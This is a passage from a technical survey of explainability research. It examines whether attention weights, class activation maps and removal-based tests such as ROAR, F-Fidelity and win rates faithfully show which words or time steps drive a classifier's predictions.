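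Rollout assumes the half-and-half split rather than deriving it from the network, and it still ignores the vectors that the weights multiply. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) describes later methods that compute norm-based scores in each layer and then combine them by rollout. These methods address both problems, though a norm still can't show whether a word counted for or against a class.

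### Jain and Wallace's two premises

Jain and Wallace's argument assumes that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word mattered, and a different pattern of attention should produce a different prediction. If the prediction stayed the same, the alternative pattern would be an equally plausible explanation.

"Attention is not Explanation" reports experiments on seven text classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries. It also covers question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The main encoder was an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, and all results are for held-out test inputs.

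To test the first premise, they ranked the words of each input by attention, by the size of the gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.44 for long film reviews, 0.07 and 0.21 for the two classes of posts about hockey or baseball, and −0.02 for one question-answering task. Agreement between attention and the leave-one-out scores was similarly weak, with averages from 0.06 to 0.47 across the seven classification datasets.

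When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word alone, agreement between the attention weights and the gradients rose to between 0.60 and 0.79 on the same seven datasets. This follows largely from the architecture. If each hidden state depends on only one word, the word's attention weight multiplies its effect on the score. The weight is then a factor both in the gradient, which they computed with the weights held fixed, and in the effect of deleting the word. In an LSTM, changing one word can change every hidden state, so the word's own weight no longer multiplies its whole effect.

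Jain and Wallace admit that any threshold for a high enough τ is subjective. τ also counts every pair of words equally, so in a discharge summary of nearly 2,000 words it mostly compares words that receive almost no attention. Two rankings could share their top five words and still get a low τ. However, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average, so the many unimportant words are unlikely to be the only reason for attention's low τ.

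To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each input's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, then searched for the weights that differed most from the original while keeping the output within 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", as a reader would expect. The search found other weights that highlighted "was", and the classifier's output was 0.01 with both sets. Random shuffling changed the output by a median of 0.006.

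Jain and Wallace found such alternatives for a large share of inputs in most datasets, even where the original attention was concentrated on one word. The main exception was the discharge summaries that the classifier labelled as diabetic, where shuffling the attention changed the predictions considerably. They suspect that a few words in these summaries reliably identify diabetes, so moving attention away from those words removes the evidence the classifier relies on.

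### Weights found by search and weights learned in training

Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation results convincing and focus on the second premise. They object first that attention provides *an* explanation, which need not be the only one. They also object that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for alternative weights separately for each input. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce those alternatives.

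The example above shows how easy the search is. The weights (0, 0.52, 0.48) also give a score of 0.56. The three weights only have to add up to 1 and give the right score, so they can vary. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that an average film review has 179 tokens, all feeding a single output in a two-class problem, so it is no surprise that the search succeeds.

That an alternative exists also doesn't make the original map unfaithful. The network computed $0.06 + 0.60 - 0.10$. The other weights would have produced the same total through $0 + 1.04 - 0.48$, a calculation the network didn't perform. The shuffling experiment is harder to dismiss because it doesn't involve searching for alternative weights. If a typical shuffle leaves the output unchanged, the hidden states must carry similar evidence, so the weights explain little about why the score is high or low.

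Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran their own tests on held-out texts. They fixed the LSTM's attention weights to be equal to see whether the classifier needed attention. They also trained a simpler network that processes each word separately and gave it various sets of attention weights, including those from the LSTM. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, IMDb contains whole reviews, and the other two datasets contain discharge summaries.

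| Encoder and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, its own attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Each word alone, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Each word alone, its own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Each word alone, attention from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
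| Each word alone, attention from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Giving every word equal attention weight lowered the LSTM's score by 0.07 on the diabetes dataset, but by only about 0.01 on SST and even less on two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter then dropped the news datasets because attention can't explain much in a task that doesn't need it. That reasoning seems right for choosing test cases, but a trained classifier may rely on its attention even when another classifier could do the same task without it.

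The simpler network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary and mark words that matter for the task. This is a weaker property than faithfulness, because weights can pick out words that are useful for predicting the label without showing how the LSTM used them. The LSTM also computes its weights after processing the whole text, so some of the benefit may come from context that was unavailable to the simpler network.

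The last row of the table comes from their answer to the per-input search. They trained a second LSTM, the adversary, to match the first one's predictions while attending differently. They measured the difference in attention by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. On IMDb, the adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original. On diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. So a model can learn very different attention and still make nearly the same predictions on some tasks, as Jain and Wallace had suspected, but this is harder to achieve on others. The simpler network did poorly with the adversary's weights on three of the four datasets.

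An adversary of this kind is a different model, with a changed encoder as well as changed attention, so both models' maps could be faithful. The adversary counts as evidence against the original map only if we assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, which is one of the assumptions Jacovi and Goldberg consider disputable.

Amini and Kosseim score how much a model's predictions change when an adversary changes its attention. They divide the change in predictions by the change in attention, each as a fraction of its maximum, so a low score means that the adversary can change the attention with little effect on the predictions. On film reviews, the score was 0.08 for an LSTM and 0.38 for an encoder that processes each word alone. They also built artificial texts of 50 to 100 tokens in which a single word revealed the label. On these, the word-by-word encoder scored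 0.82 and the LSTM 0.03. This gap is the clearest sign in these experiments that an LSTM can move information away from the word it came from.

Both encoders scored almost zero when every word in the artificial texts was informative. In that case, the score measures the attention pattern's uniqueness more than its faithfulness. If all the words carry the same evidence, any weights give the same total, but the network's own weights still describe how it reached that total.

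### Deleting what the network attended to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, ignoring how those states relate to words. Their classifiers predicted a question's topic or a review's rating, with five or ten classes. In each test they set some attention weights to zero, renormalised the rest and ran the output layer again.

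Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended item nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But the difference was often close to zero, even when the two items' attention weights differed by 0.4. Removing the most attended item also rarely changed the label. They think this is partly because a text may contain several sentences that would each be enough to classify it.

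They then removed items one at a time until the label changed, and compared different orders of removal. A good ranking should need few removals. In the three-token example, suppose the classifier assigns the label whenever the score is above zero. Ranking by attention requires removing tokens 1 and 2 to change the label, while ranking by scaled attention requires removing only token 2.

The same thing happened in the trained networks. Ranking by the gradient alone, without the weights, found a smaller set than attention did for over half the test texts in ten of the 16 models with an encoder. In all 16, the gradient found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. Scaled attention often did slightly better than the gradient alone. With recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith frequently had to remove a large part of a text hundreds of tokens long. They needed far fewer removals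 when the encoder was a convolution reaching two words to either side, and fewer again when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, examined whether a token raises or lowers the model's confidence in its prediction, which the earlier studies had ignored. For each input, they removed the item with the largest score in the heat map and measured the change in confidence. If the item's score is positive, removing it should lower confidence. With raw attention, confidence rose instead for 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. With scaled attention, it rose for 2%, 3% and 6%. In one review that the classifier labelled negative, raw attention gave positive scores to both "good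 service" and "horrible garbage".

Part of this gap comes from the test itself, because one of the three ways Liu and colleagues removed an item was to set its attention weight to zero, and scaled attention estimates the effect of doing that. A rise in confidence also doesn't prove that the removed item was evidence for another class. In the example, removing token 1 raises the score only because its support was weaker than average. Still, when removing the brightest word in an attention map makes the model more confident, it would be wrong to read that word as the main reason for the label. Liu and colleagues found that standard removal scores, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, did not detect these violations.

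Value norms did about as badly as raw weights, as one would expect from scores that cannot be negative. Scaled attention was about 14 percentage points less reliable in transformers than in the simpler networks. Adding layers to the simpler networks increased the violations for almost every method. The transformers in this study answered questions about images, so the figures may not apply to text classification.

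### Interventions and learned gates in 2026

Most of the 2019 experiments changed the attention weights at a single pooling layer. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed them in every layer and head of language models, which predict the next word instead of a label. Before the softmax, they added a bonus to the relevance score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark. They suspected that these tokens pass context along, and that attending to them more would help the models use earlier text.

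At a distance of five tokens, attention on these words rose by 16% in one model and 24% in another. None of the four models improved overall. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances but got worse at some longer ones. The larger LLaMA model got worse, though that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that attention mostly reflects what a model does rather than causing it.

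The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the shift was small in absolute terms, from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, and was not checked at the longer distances where the effect was missing. The difference between weight and contribution would also predict this result. Kobayashi and colleagues found that large weights on commas and full stops in BERT tend to fall on short vectors. If the same holds in these models, extra attention to punctuation should change little, even if extra attention to other words might change a lot.

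They also argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves a name from earlier in the text, but this is at odds with their own figures. At a distance of 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in the smaller LLaMA model and 82% in OPT-1.3B. The models ranked the correct name above all the wrong ones in 10%, 58.5% and 84% of trials respectively, so retrieval was better where attention fell less. A comparison of three models of different sizes can't settle the question, however. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) provides observational evidence consistent with their main result. In that study, a language model told to avoid a word gave it nearly the same attention whether or not the model went on to produce the word.

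The attention weights of one time series model did pass a test of faithfulness. *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) describes a network that forecasts irregular measurements such as those from intensive care. For each variable, the network keeps the latest value, the time since that reading and the recent slope, and it attends over the variables instead of the whole history. On a dataset with 37 variables, masking the three most attended variables and renormalising the weights raised the squared error by 0.0417, while masking the three least attended changed it by about −0.00001. Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful.

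That test is easy to pass because, by the removal formula above, removing an item with almost no weight barely changes the output, whatever evidence the item carries. The three-token example also passes, since removing the most attended token moves the score by 0.69 and removing the least attended moves it by 0.17, although token 1 contributes only 0.06. Serrano and Smith's comparison with gradient rankings would be a harder test. The network also adds each variable's latest value directly to its forecast, and the attention map does not show this contribution.

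However, the design avoids one of the main difficulties. When the model applies attention to a variable's vector, that vector contains only the variable's own readings, so a weight on heart rate applies to heart rate alone. The model is a forecaster, but a classifier could use the same arrangement.

*Warranted Attention* (Yu and Ha, 2026) treats attending to an item and letting it affect the output as separate. Its method multiplies each term $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ by a learned gate between 0.05 and 1, where $v_j$ is the vector that the attention reads from item $j$. The method doesn't renormalise the results, so the network can attend to an item but pass on little of it. Training lowers an item's gate when its term increases the error.

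They tried this on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset in which the model has to find the passages that support an answer. The average gate was 0.89 for supporting passages and about 0.5 for distractors, without any labels to distinguish the two. The gates had little effect on performance. The model's rate of selecting unsupported passages fell from 22.7% to 22.2%, and in some other tasks the gates didn't change performance or made it worse.

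If a model gates its attention, a heat map should show the product of attention and gate, which is the effective weight. A map of attention alone would overstate the weight of the distractors. The product is still only a weight and doesn't give the sign or size of the evidence. Yu and Ha tested it as a way to improve predictions, not as an explanation.

### Which premises survive

Jain and Wallace's first premise is still useful as a warning sign. A faithful map doesn't have to match gradients or leave-one-out scores, which can disagree with each other about a prediction. But when attention disagrees with both across many datasets, and disagrees much less when the encoder doesn't mix information between words, the mixing is the most likely cause. The second premise fails when the alternative weights come from a search on a single input. It is more useful when applied to a trained model on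 a particular task, and the results differ between diabetes and film reviews.

How much an attention map can explain depends mainly on the encoder. If the encoder processes each word alone and a single linear layer follows the pooling, scaled attention gives each word's exact share of the class score. Raw attention then ranks the words reasonably well, but it can't show which ones counted against the label. With a short convolution, each word's share also includes information from a few neighboring words. With an LSTM, scaled attention still splits the score exactly, but it splits it among hidden states that may carry information from anywhere in the text. In a transformer with many layers, none of raw attention, value norms, rollout or scaled attention is guaranteed to show how much each word contributed, so each needs testing on the model in question.

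An exact split stays exact on shifted inputs, as with class activation maps. The 2019 studies, however, all took their test texts from the same datasets as their training texts, so their figures describe only held-out inputs, not shifted ones.

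## Tests that remove the highlighted part

A class activation map or scaled attention can split a class score exactly among last-layer positions or hidden states, but most readers assume a heat map describes the words or sensor readings themselves. In a removal test, a researcher checks this assumption directly by deleting or replacing the highlighted input positions, running the classifier again and measuring how much its output changes.

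### Two scores and two curves

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class on input $x$, and let $r$ be the set of highlighted positions. Write $x_{\setminus r}$ for the input without those positions and $x_r$ for the input with nothing else. The two standard scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_r)$$

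A good map should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the highlighted positions should lower the predicted probability substantially. A small difference is better for sufficiency, since it means the probability changes little when only those positions are kept. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two differences but with accuracy instead of probability.

Both scores depend on how many positions count as highlighted. Insertion and deletion curves avoid that choice by going through every possible number. If $r_i$ contains the $i$ highest-scoring of $d$ positions, the areas under the curves are

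$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p(x_{r_i}), \qquad \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p(x_{\setminus r_i})$$

The insertion area should be large and the deletion area small. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, subtract one from the other to get a single number.

The measures can be applied to the three-token example of attention pooling, which has a score of 0.56, by using scores instead of probabilities. Attention highlights token 1. Removing that token raises the score to 1.25, so comprehensiveness is −0.69, and keeping only that token gives a score of 0.10. Scaled attention highlights token 2. Removing that token lowers the score to −0.06, so comprehensiveness is 0.62, and keeping only that token gives a score of 2.00. If an empty input scores 0, insertion area minus deletion area is 0.38 for the attention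 ranking and 1.45 for the scaled attention ranking.

### A retention of 0.79

These differences are hard to read without a scale. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, divide what the highlighted words preserve by what there was to lose:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its prediction and $\varnothing$ is an empty input. In their example, a model labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a score of 0.78. The attention map highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Those two words alone score 0.72, and an empty input scores 0.50, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79.

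Other words might have done as well, so Basu and Chakraborty compute the same figure for 50 random sets of words of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the highlighted words beat. In the example, the highlighted words beat 46 of the 50, a win rate of 92%, which Basu and Chakraborty call strong faithfulness.

That verdict is too generous for a single short text. Their own formula gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/(50 + 1), or 0.098, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Five words also make only ten pairs, so about five of the 50 random draws will be "gorgeous" and "seductive" again, and even the best possible pair would be expected to beat only about 45. A win rate becomes informative when averaged over many texts, which is how they use it in their experiments.

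### The premise and the unnatural input

The premise behind all these scores is that a fall in the output shows that the classifier used the removed part. But the output doesn't always fall when the classifier used that part. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." The classifier may have used both "great" and "liked", but masking "great" may change nothing because "liked" is enough for a positive label.

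The main objection to the premise, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017, is that the output may fall only because the altered input is strange.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They took an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. Accuracy dropped to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the labels was therefore still in the pictures, so its loss can't explain the drop. When random removal lowers accuracy this much, nearly any map will appear to have found something important.

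Text classifiers seem less affected. Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to integrated-gradients maps, so they knew which versions were worse, and checked whether removal tests ranked them correctly. With recurrent classifiers of film-review sentences and of yes/no questions about a passage, plain removal recovered the order almost perfectly. This supports using removal tests on text, although a test that can tell a clean map from a noisy copy may still fail to show which of two different methods is better.

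### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") as a remedy. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, trained a network from scratch on the damaged training images and measured its accuracy on the damaged test images. If the highest-scoring pixels were the important ones, accuracy should fall further than after random removal. They tested 18 kinds of map on three sets of photographs, training five networks for each setting. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal, and often did worse. Two methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of an image did far better.

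ROAR (remove and retrain) retrains the classifier on inputs with the highlighted features removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it, but this also replaces the classifier that the map was supposed to explain. For example, a dataset might have three features, $x_1 = z + \eta$, $x_2 = 2z + \eta$ and $x_3 = \eta$, each with a little independent noise. The label depends on the sign of $z$, and $\eta$ is a much larger disturbance common to all three features. A linear model fitted to this data computes approximately $x_2 - x_3 = 2z$. It ignores $x_1$ and uses $x_3$ to cancel the disturbance, so a faithful map must highlight $x_3$. But if $x_3$ is removed, the retrained model computes approximately $x_2 - x_1 = z$ and stays accurate, which ROAR would count against the map.

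Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data of this form, with 16 features, four of which carried information about the label. When they did not retrain the model, accuracy fell quickly even if they removed the uninformative features first, and they treated this as a flaw of testing without retraining. Part of the fall may have been genuine, since their linear model could use those features in the way just described. They acknowledge that retraining changes the model, but argue that if accuracy drops more than it does after random removal, the original model probably still found the removed inputs informative.

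Madsen and colleagues adapted ROAR to text and changed it to handle redundant words such as "great" and "liked". Their recursive version masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, computes a new map from it, and repeats the process. Once "great" is masked, a faithful map of the retrained model should highlight "liked". They tested attention and three gradient-based maps on an LSTM with attention, using eight datasets from the debate between Jain and Wallace and their critics. They also tested the gradient-based maps on RoBERTa, a transformer. No method was consistently best, and the results depended on both model and task. On the highly repetitive diabetes discharge summaries, only the recursive version showed that gradients beat random masking. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, and its results rarely justified the difference.

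In the recursive test, every map after the first explains a retrained model rather than the one that made the original decision. By the time half the text is gone, the model has been retrained several times. The result is therefore better evidence of how well a method works for a type of model on a task than of whether any map a user has seen is faithful.

Information about the label can also leak back into the damaged data. Zheng and colleagues describe one way this can happen, where the retrained network learns from the pattern of the gaps. If a map always highlights the start of one class's texts and the end of the other's, the network can predict the label from the gaps alone.

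Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found another way a retrained classifier can recover the label after removal. ROAR removes the positions with the highest scores first, so positions with negative scores remain. Suppose a map of film reviews gives positive scores to words that support the label and negative scores to words that oppose it. Removal then leaves complaints in the positive reviews and praise in the negative ones, so a retrained classifier can learn that complaints indicate a positive review.

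Cai and colleagues reversed ROAR by keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest. They tested three gradient-based methods on three small image datasets with 90% of pixels removed. All three methods again ranked below random under ROAR, but integrated gradients ranked first every time in the reversed test. Cai and colleagues also replaced full retraining with brief fine-tuning of the final layer, which was about 100 times faster and preserved more of the original classifier.

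Cai and colleagues' results undermine the claim that common heat maps are worse than random, but they do not settle which test is right. They judged the tests partly by whether integrated gradients outperformed other methods, as its theory would suggest, but one purpose of a test is to check whether that theory holds in practice. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels and found that it barely distinguished the methods. The fine-tuning version also placed integrated gradients close to random on a larger image transformer.

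All these networks classified images, but the leak matters for sequences because class activation maps have negative values, which mark evidence against the class. Removing the highest values first leaves the strongest of that evidence in place. Raw attention has no negative values, so evidence for and against the label can both rank highly and be removed together.

### Fine-tuning on masked inputs

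Zheng and colleagues make gaps familiar in another way, by fine-tuning a copy of the classifier on inputs with positions removed at random, up to a fixed share. The test never removes more than that share. If the limit is 10% of a 100-step series and the map highlights 40 steps, the test removes at most 10 of the 40, chosen at random, and averages the results over many draws. Because the training gaps are random, the copy cannot learn to predict the label from their pattern. The gaps also don't depend on any map, so the same copy can be used to test every map.

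Two experiments used an LSTM on sensor data, again with noisy versions of integrated gradients. On recordings of human activities, plain removal, ROAR and F-Fidelity all got the overall order right. On a boiler-fault dataset, when only the highlighted readings remained, the correlation with the true order was 0.22 for plain removal, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. For Grad-CAM maps of small photographs, plain removal and ROAR almost always ranked the noisier maps above the cleaner ones, while F-Fidelity got the order mostly right.

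The fine-tuned copy is closer to the original than a classifier trained from scratch, but it is still a different classifier. It has learned to handle missing positions, and may do this by relying on evidence that the original did not use. Zheng and colleagues suggest first measuring how much accuracy the original loses when random positions are masked. If it loses little, plain removal is good enough without changing the classifier.

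*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) removes the need for a retrained copy by including random masking in the fine-tuning of the classifier that people will actually use. Researchers can then run the recursive test directly on that classifier and separately check that each masked text still resembles the training data. This is the cleanest solution of the group, but an ordinary classifier already in use would first have to be fine-tuned this way.

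### Realistic replacements

A researcher can fill the gaps with realistic data instead of training the classifier to handle them. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) rebuild the masked regions with diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. They report significantly different judgments of the same maps than earlier tests gave.

A good generator may put back what was removed if the surrounding text reveals it. Given "The movie is ___. I really liked it", a language model is likely to supply another word of praise. The prediction then stays the same, even though the classifier may well have used the missing word.

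Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, tested how much the filler matters for time series. Their explanation method divides a signal into regions, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and estimates each region's importance by replacing it with a plausible alternative from a statistical generator. They scored this method and twelve others twice, once with the same realistic replacements and once with a cruder, neutral filler. The score is the correlation between each part's importance in a map and the classifier's response when that part is replaced.

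| Method | Synthetic, realistic | Synthetic, crude | Heartbeats, realistic | Heartbeats, crude | Engine sensor, realistic | Engine sensor, crude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 | 0.864 | 0.048 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 | 0.077 | 0.311 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 | 0.043 | 0.405 |

On the synthetic data, the ranking of methods reverses when the filler changes. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test", since a method does well when the test removes evidence in the same way the method does. They apply this criticism mainly to competing methods, but it applies equally to GRAIL, which computes its scores with the same realistic generator the test uses. On each of the four real datasets, at least one competing method scored higher than GRAIL with the crude filler, so the results do not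 support their claim that GRAIL still wins on real data under that kind of removal.

Menadjiev and colleagues also checked the generator's predictions against real signals and found that its uncertainty estimates were wrong, most clearly on the datasets where GRAIL scored best. The generated signals are therefore realistic only to a degree. The tests used just 20 to 100 series per dataset, and none of the twelve methods compared with GRAIL was a class activation map or an attention map.

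Møller and colleagues trained a network to produce maps with the best possible insertion and deletion areas. On one image classifier, its maps scored 0.466 when the test replaced pixels with zeros and 0.261 when it blurred them, compared with 0.191 and 0.160 for integrated gradients. The order of the methods stayed the same, but the gap between them shrank by almost two thirds. The network's maps came first on three of the four classifiers they tested. This is expected from direct optimisation and is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a ranking that changes the output as much as possible under deletion need not describe how the classifier treated the intact input.

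### Random baselines and the results of ICE

A random baseline requires no change to the classifier or the filler. The test deletes highlighted words and, separately, random words in the same way. Both deletions leave strange text, so comparing the results should cancel much of the effect of that strangeness, though not all, because some leftover fragments are stranger than others.

Basu and Chakraborty applied this idea to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, prompted to choose a label. They compared attention, averaged over all layers and heads, with gradients. They tested each map's top 20% of tokens against 50 random sets of tokens, on up to 500 texts per dataset. The English tasks were classifying the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and of whole reviews (IMDb), sorting news by topic (AG News), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another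 (e-SNLI).

They removed the other 80% of tokens in two ways. Deletion simply cuts them out. Retrieval infill replaces them with stretches of other texts from the dataset, leaving out words that point strongly to a label. In both cases the highlighted words stay, so the win rates measure sufficiency and not comprehensiveness. Some win rates for attention, in per cent, were:

| Model and task | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
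|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.2, IMDb | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| GPT-2, IMDb | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| Mistral, AG News | 51.7 | 42.7 |

Across the 21 combinations of model and shorter-text task, the median gap between the deletion and infill figures for attention was only 1.7 percentage points, and deletion gave the higher figure in two thirds of the combinations. The most extreme case was Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, where the same attention maps looked excellent under deletion and worse than random under infill, a gap of 44 points. On the long IMDb reviews, infill gave the higher figure for four of the seven models, perhaps because cutting 80% of a long review leaves little that resembles language.

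Deletion and infill test different things, so neither is the correct filler. Deletion shows whether the highlighted words are enough on their own, while infill shows whether they can outweigh unrelated material, some of which may carry evidence for another label despite the filtering. In the "gorgeous, seductive" example, the win rate drops from 92% to 44% when words such as "slow" and "familiar" fill the gaps. A classifier that relied on "gorgeous" in the original sentence can still change its prediction when "slow" appears beside it. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both figures and treating a large difference between them as a measure of uncertainty, which seems right.

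Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English settings had win rates below 50%, four for attention and 14 for gradients. The median was about 62% for attention and 50% for gradients, so gradient maps typically did no better than chance. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 settings "anti-faithful", which overstates the finding. Half are within five points of 50%, and the confidence intervals they report for other low win rates extend about five points either way. Only two are below 40%. The clearest failures are sentences such as the one about the seductive movie, where Llama-3.1's gradients highlighted "a" and did worse than every random set.

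Win rates also depend on choices unrelated to the map. On German texts, the win rate of GPT-2's attention rose from 47% to 67% when the share of highlighted tokens grew from 10% to 50%, while that of its gradients fell from 55% to 42%. On SST-2, rewording the prompt lowered attention's win rate from 73% to 43%. GPT-2 classified only 52% and 59% of the sentences correctly with those two prompts, so its decisions were hardly better than guesses. A map can still explain a guess faithfully, but removing words can then lower the model's score only slightly, so small changes can decide the comparison.

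For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty compared the win rates on e-SNLI with how well the highlighted words matched those that people had marked as reasons. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for both kinds of map, so these tests don't measure plausibility.

### What a removal score can establish

A removal test, which replaces the highlighted positions with a filler, can show that a classifier's output depends more on those positions than on random ones, for the inputs and filler tested. If two very different fillers give the same result, and the classifier stays accurate when random positions are replaced, the result is unlikely to be due to the altered inputs being unusual. But random selection is a weak baseline, because a map can beat it while missing most of what another map would find. Even maps of untrained networks sometimes beat it. Beating it is also little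 evidence that the scores within the highlighted part are in the right order.

A map's failure on a removal test is harder to interpret than a success, because the classifier may have had a second, equally good piece of evidence, as with "great" and "liked". A class activation map can also fail because the classifier's receptive fields are wide, so blanking a short highlighted stretch may leave much of its evidence in place. Removal scores can contradict the known answer in artificial tasks, differ from class to class, and rise on texts from an unfamiliar domain.

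The evidence is weakest for single decisions, which are what heat maps are supposed to explain. Basu and Chakraborty ran a version of their test on BERT, using 100 random sets for each of 500 film-review sentences, and attention did not do significantly better than random in any of them. The design made that result likely. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and if they applied their correction for multiple tests across all 500 sentences, none could pass unless at least 50 reached that minimum. Checking the map for one label requires many more random sets and a text long enough to supply them.

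## Tests in which the informative part is known

With ordinary data, nobody knows in advance what the right heat map would look like. Researchers can avoid this problem by building their own datasets. They plant a pattern that indicates the label in a known part of each sequence, train a classifier to high accuracy, and measure how much of its heat map falls on the planted part. Boniol and colleagues tested dCAM this way. The method works only if the classifier uses the planted part, and high accuracy is weak evidence that it does.

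### Planting a segment and scoring the map

A planted series has the form $x = n + f$. The background $n$, often random noise, is generated the same way in every class. The pattern $f$ differs between classes and is zero outside a window whose position the researcher records. Test series usually come from the same generator with new random numbers, so they are unseen inputs that follow the training distribution.

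Precision is the share of highlighted positions that lie inside the window, and recall is the share of the window that the map highlights. Highlighting more positions tends to raise recall and lower precision, so researchers vary the threshold and report the areas under the resulting curves.

Some benchmarks add up scores instead of counting positions. Suppose five time steps have the scores (0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2), the planted pattern occupies steps 3 and 4, and every score of 0.2 or more counts as highlighted. Counting positions gives a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1/2. Weighting by score gives a precision of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and a recall of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Weighted recall is lenient because a pattern step with a score of zero adds nothing to the sum, so a map that puts its entire score on one step of the pattern gets a perfect recall.

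### Right time step, wrong channel

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020)
introduced the design that these tests follow in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. (This Ismail is neither of the two Ismail Fawazes cited earlier.) They combined ten layouts of a planted informative part with seven kinds of background to make 70 datasets, each with series of 50 channels and 50 time steps. In most layouts, they added 1 to every planted reading for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The planted part could be a box in the middle, a box that moved from series to series, a few time steps across most channels, or a few channels over most of the series. In some layouts, only its position revealed the class.

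They trained recurrent networks, a temporal convolutional network and transformers, and reported results for models with over 95% accuracy. They tested ten attribution methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and several versions of SHAP, but no attention maps or class activation maps.

Most combinations of network and method did not reliably find the planted readings. The maps often picked out the right time steps but highlighted nearly every channel at those steps, which gave high recall and very low precision across channels. The results depended more on the network than on the method. For the LSTM, removing the highlighted readings lowered accuracy about as fast as removing random ones.

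Ismail and colleagues also tested the networks on handwritten digits. An image network produced clean maps, as did the temporal network when it received the pixels one at a time, as a single channel over 784 steps. When the temporal network received 28 channels over 28 steps, its maps mostly marked whole time steps. They leave the mechanism open, but one likely contributor is that a temporal network applies the same first-layer weights at every step. If the planted channels change from series to series, the network needs sizeable weights on every channel that might be planted, so all of those channels get large gradients wherever the network detects evidence.

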